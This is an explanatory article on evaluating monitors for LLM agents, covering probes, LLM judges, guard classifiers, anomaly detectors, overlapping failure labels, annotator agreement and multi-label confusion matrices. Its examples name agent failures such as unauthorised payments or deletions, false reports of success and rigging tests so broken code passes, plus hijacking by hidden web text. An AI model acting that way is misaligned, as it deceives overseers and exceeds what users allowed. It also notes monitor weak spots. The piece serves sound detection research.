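# Evaluating anomaly and misbehaviour detectors for AI systems when failure classes overlap

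## What is a monitor for AI failures, and what are its basic measures?

In AI safety, a monitor is a detector that scores an AI system's behaviour for signs of failure and raises an alarm when the score is high enough. Recent work mostly concerns monitors for large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots, and for agents, which are LLMs that carry out tasks by calling tools such as a mail client, a payment service or a file system. An attacker can cause a failure, for example by hiding text in a web page to hijack an agent, but a system can also fail without an attacker, for example by reporting an unfinished job as finished.

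Developers add monitors because training does not reliably prevent failures. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, give this reason for the monitors they built at Google DeepMind to catch requests for help with cyberattacks. Monitors differ in what happens after an alarm. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a monitor that reviews the whole course of a long task, whereas many older controls check one action at a time. It can pause the session and alert the user, who lets the work continue if the alarm was false. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, study a detector that scores the record of each finished session and sends the record to an analyst if it raises an alert. This detector finds hijacked sessions only after they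 end, so it cannot stop them.

Monitors also differ in whether they watch the input, the model's internal computations, its written reasoning, or its actions. Access often determines the choice. *TraceAegis* (2025) uses only tool calls logged at the network gateway, on the grounds that an agent's prompts and reasoning are often confidential.

### How the main kinds work

A probe is a small classifier trained on a model's activations, the lists of numbers that the model computes for each token (a word or piece of a word) on its way to an output. To build a simple one, an engineer collects prompts with labels, harmful or harmless, runs them through the model and saves the activations from one of the middle layers. Training then finds a weight for each number in the list, so that the weighted sum comes out high for harmful prompts and low for harmless ones. For a new prompt the probe averages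 the activations over all tokens and computes

score = σ(w · x̄ + b)

where x̄ is the averaged list of activations, w the learned weights, b a constant, and σ a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1.

The model computes its activations anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation. Kramár and colleagues report that their best probes did about as well as Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro with a detection prompt, at more than 10,000 times lower cost. Averaging over a very long prompt lets harmless text dilute a short harmful passage, so one of their designs relies on the highest-scoring tokens instead. According to *Telling FIBS* (2026), which uses probes to detect sabotage and deception, direct comparisons between probes and monitors without access to activations have given mixed results.

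An even simpler approach, and the most common, is to ask another LLM. An engineer writes a prompt that describes the misbehaviour, adds the task and the system's answer or transcript, and reads the LLM's verdict. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 LLMs this way on 3,010 cases. In one format the LLM answered only yes or no, and in the other it also had to quote the passage that showed the misbehaviour.

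AlignmentCheck, a released monitor that Abbasi and colleagues tested, goes through an agent's record step by step. At each step, an LLM receives the user's request and the agent's actions so far, and decides whether the latest action pursues a goal the user never set. A single yes flags the session. The LLM receives the tool names and arguments but not what the tools returned, so it never reads text an attacker planted there. Abbasi and colleagues derived a graded score from the yes-or-no verdicts in two ways. With an open model, they took the probability of the word "true" at each verdict and used the highest value across all steps. With a commercial model, they counted the flagged steps.

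Running a second LLM over everything can double the cost if it is as capable as the first. A cascade reduces the cost by using the probe's result alone when its score is very high or very low, and running the LLM only on the cases in between. In tests by Kramár and colleagues, a probe paired with Gemini 2.5 Flash had a lower error than Flash alone at roughly a fiftieth of the cost, although the error bars were wide.

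A guard classifier is a language model fine-tuned solely to sort content into safe and unsafe. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a family of them trained on more than 1.19 million examples. They have a third verdict, "controversial", for content whose harmfulness depends on context or on whose policy applies. A streaming version scores each token as the monitored model writes it, so a system can cut off an answer midway. For agents, the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory's *AgentDoG 1.5* (2026) presents guard models that judge a complete run. They label the run safe or unsafe and identify where the risk came from, how the agent failed, and what harm could follow. Their training used only about 1,000 examples.

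Anomaly detectors, in the strict sense, are trained without examples of failures. The basic method, used in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (2025), is to run prompts from a trusted dataset through a model, fit a detector to the distribution of the resulting activations, and score new cases by how anomalous they are. The trusted data define what counts as normal. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) also starts from trusted data but uses influence functions, which measure how far two cases depend on the same model parameters. A case that has little in common with the trusted examples by this measure looks anomalous.

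A detector's performance depends heavily on how it represents a case. *Trajectory Guard* (2026) reports a first attempt that averaged all the steps of an agent's run into one vector and applied standard outlier detectors. These scored below 0.70 on F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that combines the share of anomalies caught with the share of alarms that were right. Averaging had obscured the anomalous step, a problem that probes also have with long prompts. A second attempt compared the run with its intended task and reached about 0.82, but it did not transfer well between formats.

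### Known failures and departures from normal

Probes and guard classifiers usually learn from examples of the failures they are meant to catch. They detect known failures but may miss those unlike the examples. Yang and colleagues tested this by training a small open model on 153,581 samples of kinds that are fairly easy to construct. The model improved mainly on similar misbehaviour, and the gains did not reliably extend to strategies absent from its training data. Similarly, *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) found that an established recipe for deception probes performed poorly across a varied set of deception datasets.

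The main argument for detecting departures from normal is that it requires no list of failures. *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (2025) makes this argument for robots, since listing every way a robot could fail is practically infeasible. At best, its detectors, built without failure data, averaged about 76% balanced accuracy in simulation. Balanced accuracy is the mean of the share of failures caught and the share of successes not flagged, so random guessing would score 50%. The result is clearly better than chance, but a robot's owner would still want higher accuracy.

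An anomaly detector can make mistakes because unusual and bad are different properties. It can flag a harmless task of a kind missing from the trusted data, and it can miss a failure that looks like routine work. If the trusted data contains unnoticed failures, the detector has learned to treat them as normal.

A detector's name is a poor guide to which sort it is. *TrajAD* (2026) describes its task as anomaly detection, yet its dataset combines normal runs with anomalous ones. Abbasi and colleagues list the detectors from eleven evaluations in a table, which mentions training on benign traces for only one. Prompted LLMs don't fit neatly into either group. They need no task-specific training on examples of failure or normal behaviour, and their standard for what counts as a failure comes from the prompt and their general training.

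### From a score to a confusion matrix

A score becomes an alarm only once someone has set a threshold. Usually, a score above the threshold triggers the alarm, but some evaluations also count a score equal to it. This choice hardly matters for a fine-grained score, but with a coarse one, such as the number of flagged steps, many sessions can have scores equal to the threshold, and the choice determines whether they all trigger alarms.

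The unit of alarm is what one alarm counts against: a step, a session or a whole task. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) treats it as a separate choice from the score and the threshold. A false alarm rate means little without its unit, because the same monitor can have very different rates per step and per session. Suppose a monitor wrongly flags 5% of harmless steps and a session has ten steps. If the errors are independent, about 40% of harmless sessions (1 − 0.95¹⁰) will have at least one false alarm. If errors tend to occur together, that figure will be lower, though never below 5%.

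To evaluate the alarms, an evaluator also needs a reference label for each unit, which the evaluation treats as the truth. People often supply these labels, but sometimes a check in the environment does. In AgentDojo, a benchmark for hijacked agents, an automatic check determines whether the attacker's goal was reached. Tabulating the reference labels against the alarms gives the confusion matrix, which in its basic form has two rows and two columns.

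| | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Failure | true positive (TP) | false negative (FN) |
| Normal | false positive (FP) | true negative (TN) |

The basic measures are ratios of these counts:

- Recall, or the true positive rate, is the share of failures that raise an alarm: TP / (TP + FN).
- The false positive rate is the share of normal cases that raise an alarm: FP / (FP + TN).
- Precision is the share of alarms that are failures: TP / (TP + FP).
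- Prevalence is the share of all cases that are failures: (TP + FN) / (TP + FN + FP + TN).

Terms vary between papers. Yang and colleagues report a miss rate, which is one minus recall, and a "false alarm rate", which is another name for the false positive rate.

Recall and the false positive rate should be reported together, because either is easy to perfect alone. A monitor that flags everything has 100% recall, and one that flags nothing has a false positive rate of zero. Recall is calculated only from failures, in the top row of the matrix, and the false positive rate only from normal cases, in the bottom row, so neither depends on how common failures are. Precision uses both rows and falls as failures become rarer, even if the monitor stays the same.

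### Two meanings of overlap

Failure classes can overlap in their labels or in their scores, and the remedies are different.

Label overlap means that one case correctly belongs to two or more failure classes. *HINTBench* (2026), a benchmark of agents that go wrong without any attack, discusses an agent that sends an email without the user's authorisation. If the email contains private data, this is both an unauthorised action and a privacy leak. In such cases, HINTBench annotators label the direct mechanism of the failure, here the breach of what the user wanted, and not its possible consequence. The resulting single label does not record the privacy leak.

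Score overlap means that a monitor gives similar scores to cases of different classes, or to failures and normal cases. It occurs often in cybersecurity, where, as Kramár and colleagues point out, harmful requests closely resemble common and valuable requests from people defending their own systems. A defender's request is then a hard negative, a normal case that resembles a failure. When hard negatives and attacks score in the same range, any threshold will either let some attacks through or flag some defenders' requests.

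A better monitor can reduce score overlap, but even a perfect one would not remove label overlap, which comes from the failures themselves and from how people define the classes.

### An invented example with 100,000 sessions

The company and all the figures in this example are invented. The company runs 100,000 agent sessions under a monitor that flags whole sessions. Suppose that 400 of the sessions contain a failure and that the company knows which ones, although no real company could.

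There are three failure classes. Class A is an unauthorised action, such as paying an invoice that the user only wanted checked. Class B is a false report, such as announcing that a backup succeeded when the backup tool returned an error. Class C is gaming a test, such as editing the test until broken code passes. Some sessions belong to two classes. A session belongs to A and B if the agent deletes a folder without permission and then reports the folder untouched, and to B and C if the agent rigs a test and then claims the code works.

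| Failure classes in the session | Sessions | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A only | 150 | 120 | 30 |
| B only | 100 | 40 | 60 |
| C only | 50 | 10 | 40 |
| A and B | 60 | 54 | 6 |
| B and C | 40 | 20 | 20 |
| All failures | 400 | 244 | 156 |
| No failure | 99,600 | 996 | 98,604 |

Apart from the subtotal, each session appears in exactly one row, so none is counted twice. The last two rows form the confusion matrix, with 244 true positives and 156 false negatives in the first, and 996 false positives and 98,604 true negatives in the second. Overall recall is 244 / 400, or 61%, and the false positive rate is 996 / 99,600, or 1%. The 61% combines groups of sessions that the monitor catches at very different rates. Calculating recall for each class requires first deciding how to count the 100 sessions that belong to two classes.

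## When do failure classes overlap, and who decides the right label?

The invented company already knew that 100 of its failed sessions belonged to two classes. In practice, someone has to read the record of each session and pick labels from a list, and two careful readers can choose different labels. Changing the list or the rule for resolving disagreements can change a monitor's measured recall even if the monitor raises the same alarms.

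### Where the overlap comes from

Some classes overlap because their definitions mean nearly the same thing. TRAIL is a benchmark of 148 recorded agent runs in which annotators marked 841 errors, using more than 20 categories. Madvil, Dym and colleagues (2026), in *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents*, criticise two of these categories. "Goal Deviation", listed under planning errors, means the system deviated from its task or subtask. "Instruction Non-compliance", listed under reasoning errors, means it failed to perform the task and did something else. In one run, an agent answered from the model's own knowledge when it should have used a search tool. TRAIL's annotators gave both labels to the same span (one logged unit of work, here a single model call) and cited the skipped search as evidence for each. They rated the goal deviation as high severity and the non-compliance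 as medium.

Madvil and colleagues work at the company Deepchecks and use TRAIL to test their own evaluation framework. They have some interest in showing that TRAIL's categories are unclear, because an LLM had to translate the framework's findings into those categories. But the two definitions do describe the same thing, as anyone can check by comparing them. The example comes from one run, so it doesn't show how common such double labels are.

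The same critique found that annotators were inconsistent about where they located the same error. An agent repeatedly called a page-scrolling tool with malformed arguments. Annotators attached the error to the tool's span in two steps, then to the span of the model that wrote the arguments in the next two. A monitor that consistently flagged the model's span would match the reference labels in only two of these four steps.

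Failure classes also overlap because long runs contain many failures. In *AGENTRX*, Barke, Goyal and colleagues (2026) marked every failure in 44 failed runs of Magentic-One, a multi-agent system for web and file tasks. They found 295 failures, and 68% of the runs had at least two. If a detector flags whole runs, such a run can belong to several classes even when the label of each step is clear.

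A single defect can also produce several symptoms. Prejzner (2026), in *Quantization Thresholds Replicate, Failure Modes Do Not*, tested three Polish language models on tasks with weather tools, storing each model's weights at six levels of numerical precision. One model often wrote a tool's name in the wrong field, an error Prejzner describes as "one defect, two tags". The parser rejected the step, which produced a format tag. Because the tool never ran, a required call was missing, which produced a second tag for the wrong order of calls.

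Finally, a list of failure classes can mix causes, acts and harms. *ATBench* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that assesses a company for funding. A data tool returns a tampered fraud warning, the agent reports the company as high-risk, and the company is refused funding. "Corrupted tool feedback" describes the cause, "misleading information" the act, and "unfair allocation" the harm. An annotator who may choose only one label has to choose among them even though all three are correct.

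### Four remedies and their costs

Barke and colleagues give each failed run one label. Their annotators mark all the failures in the run, find the earliest one from which the agent does not recover, and assign this critical step to one of nine categories. A checklist of yes-or-no questions helps with close cases. For example, departing from a correct plan belongs to a different category than having a wrong plan. The benchmark covers 170 failed runs and stores the other marked failures so users can study them.

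An evaluation that uses only the critical label ignores failures from which the agent recovered. This makes sense for debugging but less sense for monitoring, because an agent that leaks a file and then completes its task has still leaked the file. Deciding when a run became unrecoverable also takes judgement. Barke and colleagues disagree with an older benchmark, Who&When, about one run in which the system recovered from the marked error by switching to another of its agents. They think the run became unrecoverable only later, after an error about a file that the system had made up.

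*HINTBench* annotators label individual steps and resolve ambiguity with five questions in a fixed order:

1. Did the user authorise the action?
2. Could the system support it?
3. Did the agent have evidence for its claims about external facts?
4. Did it follow the required process before acting?
5. Did it keep track of what had already happened?

The first "no" determines the label. If an agent books a hotel without permission and also fails to confirm the price, the step gets the authorisation label and the missing confirmation is not recorded. Annotators mark distinct failures as separate steps where possible, so fewer failures go unrecorded. The order is meant to make the labels reproducible and does not rank severity. It mainly limits evaluation of the later classes, because recall for the fifth can be calculated only from steps that violated none of the first four.

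Prejzner's study shows how much the order of checks can affect the labels. An automatic classifier checked each failed run for a wrong final answer, then for a format error, then for signs of tool misuse, and the first match became the label. For PLLuM, one of the three models, it labelled 130 of 140 failures as arithmetic errors. But 90 of the 140 had both a wrong answer and signs of tool misuse, and only 39 fitted a single class. Reversing the order would change the label of 101 failures, or 72%. A developer relying on the original labels might try to improve PLLuM's arithmetic, even though the reversed order would label most of the same failures as tool misuse.

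Prejzner noticed this and based the conclusions about PLLuM on counts of all the tags. A second implementation of the classifier, written from the description of the rules, gave exactly the same counts. Repeatable labels can therefore still depend on an arbitrary choice. An evaluator can check for this in any ordered scheme, as long as the annotators answer every question instead of stopping at the first match.

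Li and colleagues separate three things that a flat list mixes together: the source of the risk (8 categories), the way the agent failed (14) and the resulting harm (10). Each unsafe run gets one primary label for each, so annotators can record all three descriptions of the funding case. Within each list, however, they still have to choose the label most central to the chain of events, and any second source, failure or harm is lost.

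The separation works less well for failure mode, the way the agent failed. When three annotators independently labelled 50 unsafe runs, their choices matched the benchmark's final labels 84.7% of the time for source and for harm, but only 67.3% for failure mode. One published case suggests that this is because the definitions overlap. An agent changes a medical record to show a positive COVID-19 result without the required verification, although another record shows a negative one. The final label is "Procedural Deviation or Inaction", but "Unconfirmed or Over-privileged Action" seems to fit as well, since its definition includes high-stakes actions without safeguards such as verification. The best model evaluated got 16.5% of the failure modes right, which is poor, though the annotators' 67.3% is a fairer comparison than 100%.

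In this benchmark, the generator first selected the labels (a source, a failure mode and a harm), then wrote a run to match. Two reviewers checked each run and its labels, and a third settled disagreements. The review changed only 5 of 1,000 safe-or-unsafe verdicts, but it changed 165 finer labels across 129 of the roughly 500 unsafe runs. Some errors may remain, because reviewers who see a proposed label may be inclined to accept it.

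Annotators don't have to choose between overlapping classes if they can assign more than one label. In *Repair or Resample?*, Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026) had three annotators independently label 536 failed runs of multi-agent systems with every category that applied. The four categories were breaking a task constraint, repeating steps without progress, leaving a runtime problem unresolved, and acting inconsistently with the plan or the outcome. The annotators also chose one primary category for each run, so an evaluator can use either kind of label.

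When a run can have several labels, classes can become too broad to distinguish much. The final labels average 2.77 of the four categories per run, and the inconsistency category applies to 466 of the 536 runs (87%). A monitor's recall for that category will usually be close to its recall for all failures, so reporting it separately adds little. Annotators also agree less often on a whole set of labels than on one. All three chose exactly the same set in 280 runs (52%) and the same primary category in 459 (86%).

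### What kappa measures

Raw agreement can look high simply because one label is very common. If two annotators each call 90% of sessions normal and choose which ones at random, they will agree on 82% of sessions (0.9² + 0.1²). Kappa corrects for this:

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Here Pₒ is the observed share of agreement and Pₑ is the share expected by chance, given how often annotators use each label. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Cohen's kappa compares two annotators, while Fleiss' kappa handles three or more by averaging Pₒ over all pairs.

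For the exact label sets of Luan and colleagues, pairs of annotators agreed 64.7% of the time and Fleiss' kappa was 0.574, which together imply a chance agreement of about 17%. For the primary category, pairs agreed 89.9% of the time, but kappa was only 0.622. These figures imply a chance agreement of about 73%, which is possible only if the annotators put roughly 84% of their choices into a single category. That is hard to reconcile with the final labels, where the largest primary category holds 38% of the runs. This discrepancy is worth resolving before using the primary labels to compare monitors.

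An overall kappa can also hide low agreement on a single class. In the same study, kappa was about 0.7 for the presence of three of the categories but 0.374 for repetition without progress. Annotators had trouble telling a reasonable retry from a stuck agent. A monitor may have low recall on this class partly because people disagree about what belongs in it.

*Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports similar variation. Two annotators independently applied 12 failure-mode labels to 200 runs in which leading models had failed hard tasks. Their pooled kappa was 0.66, but half of the modes had a kappa below 0.5. The team then used an LLM, Gemini 3.1 Pro, to label 6,028 runs. Its kappa against the human reference labels was 0.51, so the statistics for the larger set are based on a labelling method that only moderately matched human labels.

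The published agreement figures come from very different tasks:

| Work | What annotators judged | Annotators and cases | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barke and colleagues | Failure labels under a shared taxonomy | 3 annotators, 30 runs | Mean Cohen's κ 0.89 |
| Shi and colleagues | 12 failure modes, pooled | 2 annotators, 200 runs | κ 0.66 |
| Luan and colleagues | Exact set of categories | 3 annotators, 536 runs | Fleiss' κ 0.574 |
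| *HINTBench* | Accept or reject a candidate run | 3 annotators, 1,147 runs | Fleiss' κ 0.54 |
| Li and colleagues | Failure mode, compared with the final label | 3 annotators, 50 runs | 67.3% match, not corrected for chance |

These figures can't be used to rank the datasets by quality. The 0.89 comes from only 30 runs, under a scheme that allows one label at the critical step, which is easier to agree on than a full set of labels. The 0.54 for *HINTBench* measures agreement on whether to keep a run, so it is not direct evidence of how reliably people apply its five classes.

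### How the rule for disputes changes recall

After annotators disagree, someone still has to produce a reference label. Suppose the invented company asks three annotators to look for false reports, without telling them which sessions raised an alarm. At least one annotator marks a false report in 250 sessions. The monitor catches most of the clear cases and few of the doubtful ones:

| Annotators who marked a false report | Sessions | Alarm | Share with alarm |
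|---|---:|---:|---:|
| All three | 120 | 84 | 70% |
| Two | 50 | 25 | 50% |
| One | 80 | 16 | 20% |

The same alarms give different recall depending on how the company handles disagreements over labels. If it counts every session that anyone marked, recall is 125 / 250, or 50%. With a majority vote, recall is 109 / 170, or 64%. If the company discards every disputed session, recall is 84 / 120, or 70%.

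The false positive rate can change too. Under the majority rule, a session marked by only one annotator counts as normal unless it contains another failure, so an alarm on it is a false positive. Under the union rule, the same alarm is a true positive. If the company discards disputed sessions, the alarm is left out of the confusion matrix. The size of the effect depends on the monitor. If it caught doubtful sessions as often as clear ones, recall would be the same under every rule.

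Luan and colleagues had a fourth annotator read each run along with the three sets of labels and make the final decision, instead of using any of these rules. The final labels matched the union of the three sets in 423 of the 536 runs. In the other 113, the fourth annotator added 123 category labels that nobody had proposed and removed 69 that at least one person had, including 16 on which all three had agreed. This method lets an expert correct a shared mistake, which no vote can do. But the final labels then depend heavily on one person, and the agreement figures cover only the other three.

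*HINTBench* dropped the candidate runs its annotators disagreed on. Three annotators voted to accept or reject each of 1,147 runs. They unanimously accepted 685, unanimously rejected 131, and split on the remaining 331 (29%). The synthetic part of the benchmark comes only from the 685 accepted runs.

Discarding disputed runs probably makes the benchmark easier than real use, where a monitor also meets runs that people disagree about. If monitors struggle with those runs too, recall will be higher on the benchmark than in use. This is an inference from how the builders selected the runs, and not a measured effect. Annotators may have rejected some runs because the generator had written them badly, which would weaken the inference, since dropping those runs would improve the benchmark without removing any real borderline failures. An advantage of discarding disputed runs is that a developer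 can't easily blame them when a monitor does badly.

### Keeping disagreement as a graded label

Evaluators can also keep annotators' disagreement in the reference label. If two of three annotators mark a false report, the session gets a label of 2/3 for that class. Recall is then the sum of the labels for sessions with an alarm, divided by the sum of the labels for all sessions. In the company's example, this gives 106 / 180, or 59%.

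The main argument for graded labels is that they keep information that a single verdict discards. An evaluator can report recall separately for clear and disputed cases, and see whether a new monitor has improved on clear failures or only agrees more with one annotator about doubtful ones. Luan and colleagues released all their initial annotations, so others can recalculate results under whichever rule they prefer. An evaluator who wanted to include *HINTBench*'s disputed runs, by contrast, would need the discarded candidates and their votes.

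Graded labels take a lot of time because several people have to read every case. Barke and colleagues report an average of 20 to 24 minutes per run, depending on the kind of task, and 62.5 hours for one pass through their 170 runs. Three independent passes at that speed would take about 188 hours. Three votes would still allow only four values (0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1), and different annotators might well have given the same run a different value.

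A graded label also mixes real ambiguity with mistakes. A value of 1/3 can mean that the case is borderline, or that two people overlooked the evidence. Unanimous annotators can also be wrong. In the study by Luan and colleagues, a fourth annotator added 123 labels, 86 of them for repetition without progress, and each would have had a graded value of zero. Statistical corrections for labelling error need an estimate of how often such mistakes happen, which the votes alone do not provide.

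Weighted recall is also harder to explain than "the share of failures that raised an alarm". A company deciding whether to pause an agent or notify a customer still needs a yes or no for each session. It can get one by setting a cut-off on the graded labels, but it should do this before looking at the monitor's results, since the choice of cut-off can change recall by as much as 20 points, as in the example.

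## How do you count hits and misses when one case belongs to several classes?

An evaluator cannot use the ordinary multi-class confusion matrix when one session can have several labels. That matrix has a row for each true class and a column for each predicted class, and each case adds one to a single cell, so the classes must be mutually exclusive. Suppose an agent deletes a folder without permission and then reports it untouched, and the monitor correctly identifies both an unauthorised action (class A) and a false report (class B). Counting every pairing of a true class with a predicted class puts one count in row A, column B and another in row B, column A. Both look like errors, although the monitor made none. Heydarian, Doyle and Samavi (2022), in *MLCM*, call the ordinary matrix undefined for cases with several labels.

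### One table for each class

The simplest alternative is a separate two-by-two table for each class. The function `sklearn.metrics.multilabel_confusion_matrix` in scikit-learn, a widely used Python library, returns these tables. A session that belongs to two classes then counts once in each class's table. In the invented company's data, 100 of the 400 failed sessions belong to two classes, so the tables hold 500 class labels in total.

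| Class | Sessions with this class | Alarm | No alarm | Recall |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| A, unauthorised action | 210 | 174 | 36 | 82.9% |
| B, false report | 200 | 114 | 86 | 57.0% |
| C, gaming a test | 90 | 30 | 60 | 33.3% |

If a monitor raises an alarm without naming a class, it makes more sense to compare each class with the sessions that contain no failure than with all other sessions. Comparing class A with all other sessions would count 70 alarms on sessions with only B or C failures as false positives, even though those alarms found real failures. With only failure-free sessions as the negatives, the false positive rate is the same 1% for all three classes. If the monitor does name classes, comparing A with all other sessions is the right way to check whether it applies the name "A" correctly.

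There are several ways to combine the three recalls into one figure:

- The macro average is the plain mean of the class recalls: (82.9 + 57.0 + 33.3) / 3 = 57.7%.
- The micro average adds up the counts before dividing: (174 + 114 + 30) / 500 = 63.6%.
- Any-failure recall ignores classes and counts each session once: 244 / 400 = 61%.

The micro average is higher than any-failure recall because it counts two-class sessions twice, and this monitor catches 74% of those but only 57% of one-class sessions. The macro average is the lowest because class C, with only 90 sessions, counts as much as class A. Most companies would first want to know how many bad sessions get through, which any-failure recall shows. A macro average is better for spotting a neglected class, but a handful of cases can change it a lot. Madvil and colleagues report that some evaluators have a perfect F1 on rare errors in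 TRAIL, such as timeouts, which they attribute to the tiny number of cases. TRAIL's headline score weights each category by its size, so those perfect scores hardly affect it.

### Recall by combination

Class B's 57% recall combines three groups. The monitor catches 40% of the sessions with a false report alone, 50% of those that also involve gaming a test, and 90% of those that also involve an unauthorised action. In that last group, it may well be reacting to the unauthorised action rather than the false report. If the company stopped its agents from taking unauthorised actions, and nothing else changed, recall for false reports would drop to 60 / 140, or 42.9%, even though the monitor would be no worse than before.

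The comparison doesn't prove that the unauthorised action causes the alarm. Sessions with two failures may be longer, for example, which would give the monitor more chances to raise an alarm. To test this, the company could remove the unauthorised action from some of the recorded sessions, leave the false report in, and run the monitor on them again.

Forcing every session into one class hides these groups and makes recall depend on an arbitrary order. Suppose one evaluator assigns each session to the first class that fits in the order A, B, C, and another uses the order C, B, A:

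| Class | All labels kept | One label, order A, B, C | One label, order C, B, A |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A | 82.9% | 82.9% | 80.0% |
| B | 57.0% | 42.9% | 58.75% |
| C | 33.3% | 20.0% | 33.3% |

The two evaluators have the same sessions and alarms, but their figures for false reports differ by almost 16 points. A reader who found the figures in two separate papers might conclude that one monitor was much better.

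Reporting results for every combination of classes soon becomes impractical. Three classes have seven possible combinations, five have 31, and twelve have 4,095, most of which will never occur. A workable compromise is to report results for each class overall, when it occurs alone, and when it occurs with at least one other class.

### Raising an alarm and naming the failure

So far the monitor has only raised alarms. Suppose that each alarm now also names one or more classes. The company can record the names in a multi-label confusion matrix by following a few rules for each true label in a session:

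1. If the monitor names the class, the label counts in that class's own column.
2. If the alarm leaves out the class and names one that the session doesn't belong to, the label counts in the column of the wrong name.
3. If the alarm leaves out the class but names nothing wrong, the label counts as left out.
4. If there is no alarm, the label counts in the last column.

Sessions without a failure get their own row. With invented figures for the names, the matrix could look like this:

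| True class | Named A | Named B | Named C | Left out | No alarm |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| A | 156 | 12 | 0 | 6 | 36 |
| B | 10 | 72 | 0 | 32 | 86 |
| C | 0 | 4 | 12 | 14 | 60 |
| No failure | 520 | 380 | 96 | – | 98,604 |

The first three rows add up to 500 labels because a session with two classes appears in two rows. The monitor raises an alarm in 114 of the 200 sessions with a false report but names the false report in only 72. Most of the difference comes from sessions in which it names the other failure but not the false report.

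There is no single standard for a multi-label confusion matrix. Heydarian and colleagues tested theirs on heart recordings with nine classes and film posters with eighteen. Krstinic, Seric and Slapnicar (2023), in *Comments on “MLCM”*, disputed the statement by Heydarian and colleagues that there was no similar earlier work. Erbani, Portier and colleagues (2024), in *Confusion Matrices*, note that researchers have proposed different matrices for single-label, multi-label and graded-label problems. Anyone who publishes a multi-label matrix should therefore publish the counting rules with it.

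Two common measures reduce the names to one number. Exact-set match is the share of sessions for which the monitor names all the true classes and no others. In the example this happens in 166 of the 400 failed sessions, or 41.5%. Hamming loss treats every class in every session as a separate yes-or-no decision and gives the share of wrong decisions:

Hamming loss = (true labels left out + wrong labels added) / (sessions × classes)

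For the failed sessions it is (260 + 26) / (400 × 3), or 23.8%. It is less strict than exact-set match because naming one of two classes correctly gets partial credit.

Both measures become useless if the evaluator includes all 100,000 sessions, because normal sessions far outnumber failures. Exact-set match rises to 98.8% and Hamming loss falls to 0.43%, but a monitor that never raised an alarm would do better on both, with 99.6% and 0.17%.

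### Detection and naming in *HINTBench*

*HINTBench* scores failure detection and failure classification separately, on runs that average 24 steps. The main results cover 536 synthetic runs, 400 of them with failures. Models first judged whether a run was unsafe. In a separate task they listed the risky steps and assigned each to one of five classes, and in another they chose among twelve finer subtypes. A risky step counted as located if the model named a step within three steps of it. Three people trained on the annotation guidelines did the same tasks without having seen the reference labels.

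| | People | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Unsafe runs flagged | 94.5% | 87.5% | 85.5% |
| Safe runs flagged | 11.0% | 24.3% | 40.4% |
| Risky steps located | 89.3% | 58.6% | 58.4% |
| Located, with the right class | 81.3% | 45.3% | 46.1% |
| Located, with the right subtype | 72.9% | 40.7% | 39.5% |

Part of the drop from flagging runs to locating steps occurs because a synthetic unsafe run contains one to three planted failures, and a model can flag the run after noticing only one. Some of the naming errors are debatable, because a reasonable second label for a step counts as wrong. The models' instructions included ways to tell certain pairs of classes apart but left out the full order of priority that the annotators used. Even so, people lost only 8 points between locating a step and naming its class, while the two models lost 12 or 13 from a much lower starting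 score.

The classes differ a great deal. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the benchmark's confusion matrix comes to this:

| True class | Right class | Wrong class | Missed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Action the user didn't authorise | 59.6% | 15.6% | 24.8% |
| Action the system couldn't support | 30.9% | 31.5% | 37.6% |
| Factual claim without evidence | 14.0% | 22.3% | 63.7% |
| Required process skipped | 12.4% | 38.8% | 48.8% |
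| Wrong account of what had happened | 47.4% | 21.1% | 31.4% |

Claude misses most unsupported factual claims. It finds about half of the skipped processes but assigns three-quarters of those to the wrong class, most often "unauthorised". The mistake is understandable, since a payment sent without the required confirmation is close to a payment nobody approved. GPT-5.5 has similar trouble with unsupported claims and skipped processes, and it recognises far fewer wrong accounts of what happened than Claude does (24.1% against 47.4%).

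These matrices don't fully agree with the benchmark's headline scores. Their percentages fit class sizes of 161, 149, 193, 201 and 274, which add up to the benchmark's 978 risky steps. With those sizes, Claude located and correctly named 33% of the steps and GPT-5.5 27%, well below the 45% and 46% in the main results. The three-step tolerance could explain some of the gap, because when a model makes several predictions near one failure, the headline score can count the one with the right class while the matrix counts another. The pattern of confusions is probably still informative, but the exact rates are less certain.

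A detector can also score well at flagging unsafe runs while often failing to name the class of failure. *HINTBench* includes 30 unsafe runs reconstructed from real cases, six for each class. Claude flagged all six runs with an unsupported factual claim, though in the synthetic runs it found and named that class only 14% of the time. It may have flagged the six for other reasons, and six runs are very few. Among the reconstructed runs, it most often missed actions the system couldn't support, flagging three of six.

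Detection depends on how much of the run is available. When the benchmark cut off each unsafe run right after its first risky action, GPT-5.5's recall fell from 85.5% to 45%, the best of the general models. Some decline is expected because the shortened runs leave out later failures and the consequences of the first. But a monitor meant to stop an agent early would have to work from such partial runs.

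TRAIL shows almost the opposite difficulty. Madvil and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 whole software-engineering runs and compared its list of errors with the annotations. The model's F1 score for the categories was 0.504, but only 7% of the locations it gave were right, and only 1.4% of its predictions had both the right location and the right category. TRAIL counts a location as right only if it names the exact logged unit of work, so locating an error is harder there than in *HINTBench*. The location score is also closer to precision than to recall, because it covers only the errors that the model reported.

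### When a wrong name does no harm

Misclassifying a failure matters if it leads to the wrong response. Suppose the company responds to both unauthorised actions and false reports by pausing the session and having an employee check what the agent did. For a rigged test, it withdraws the code and reruns the tests elsewhere. Confusing an unauthorised action with a false report then doesn't affect the response, but classifying a rigged test as a false report leaves bad code in use.

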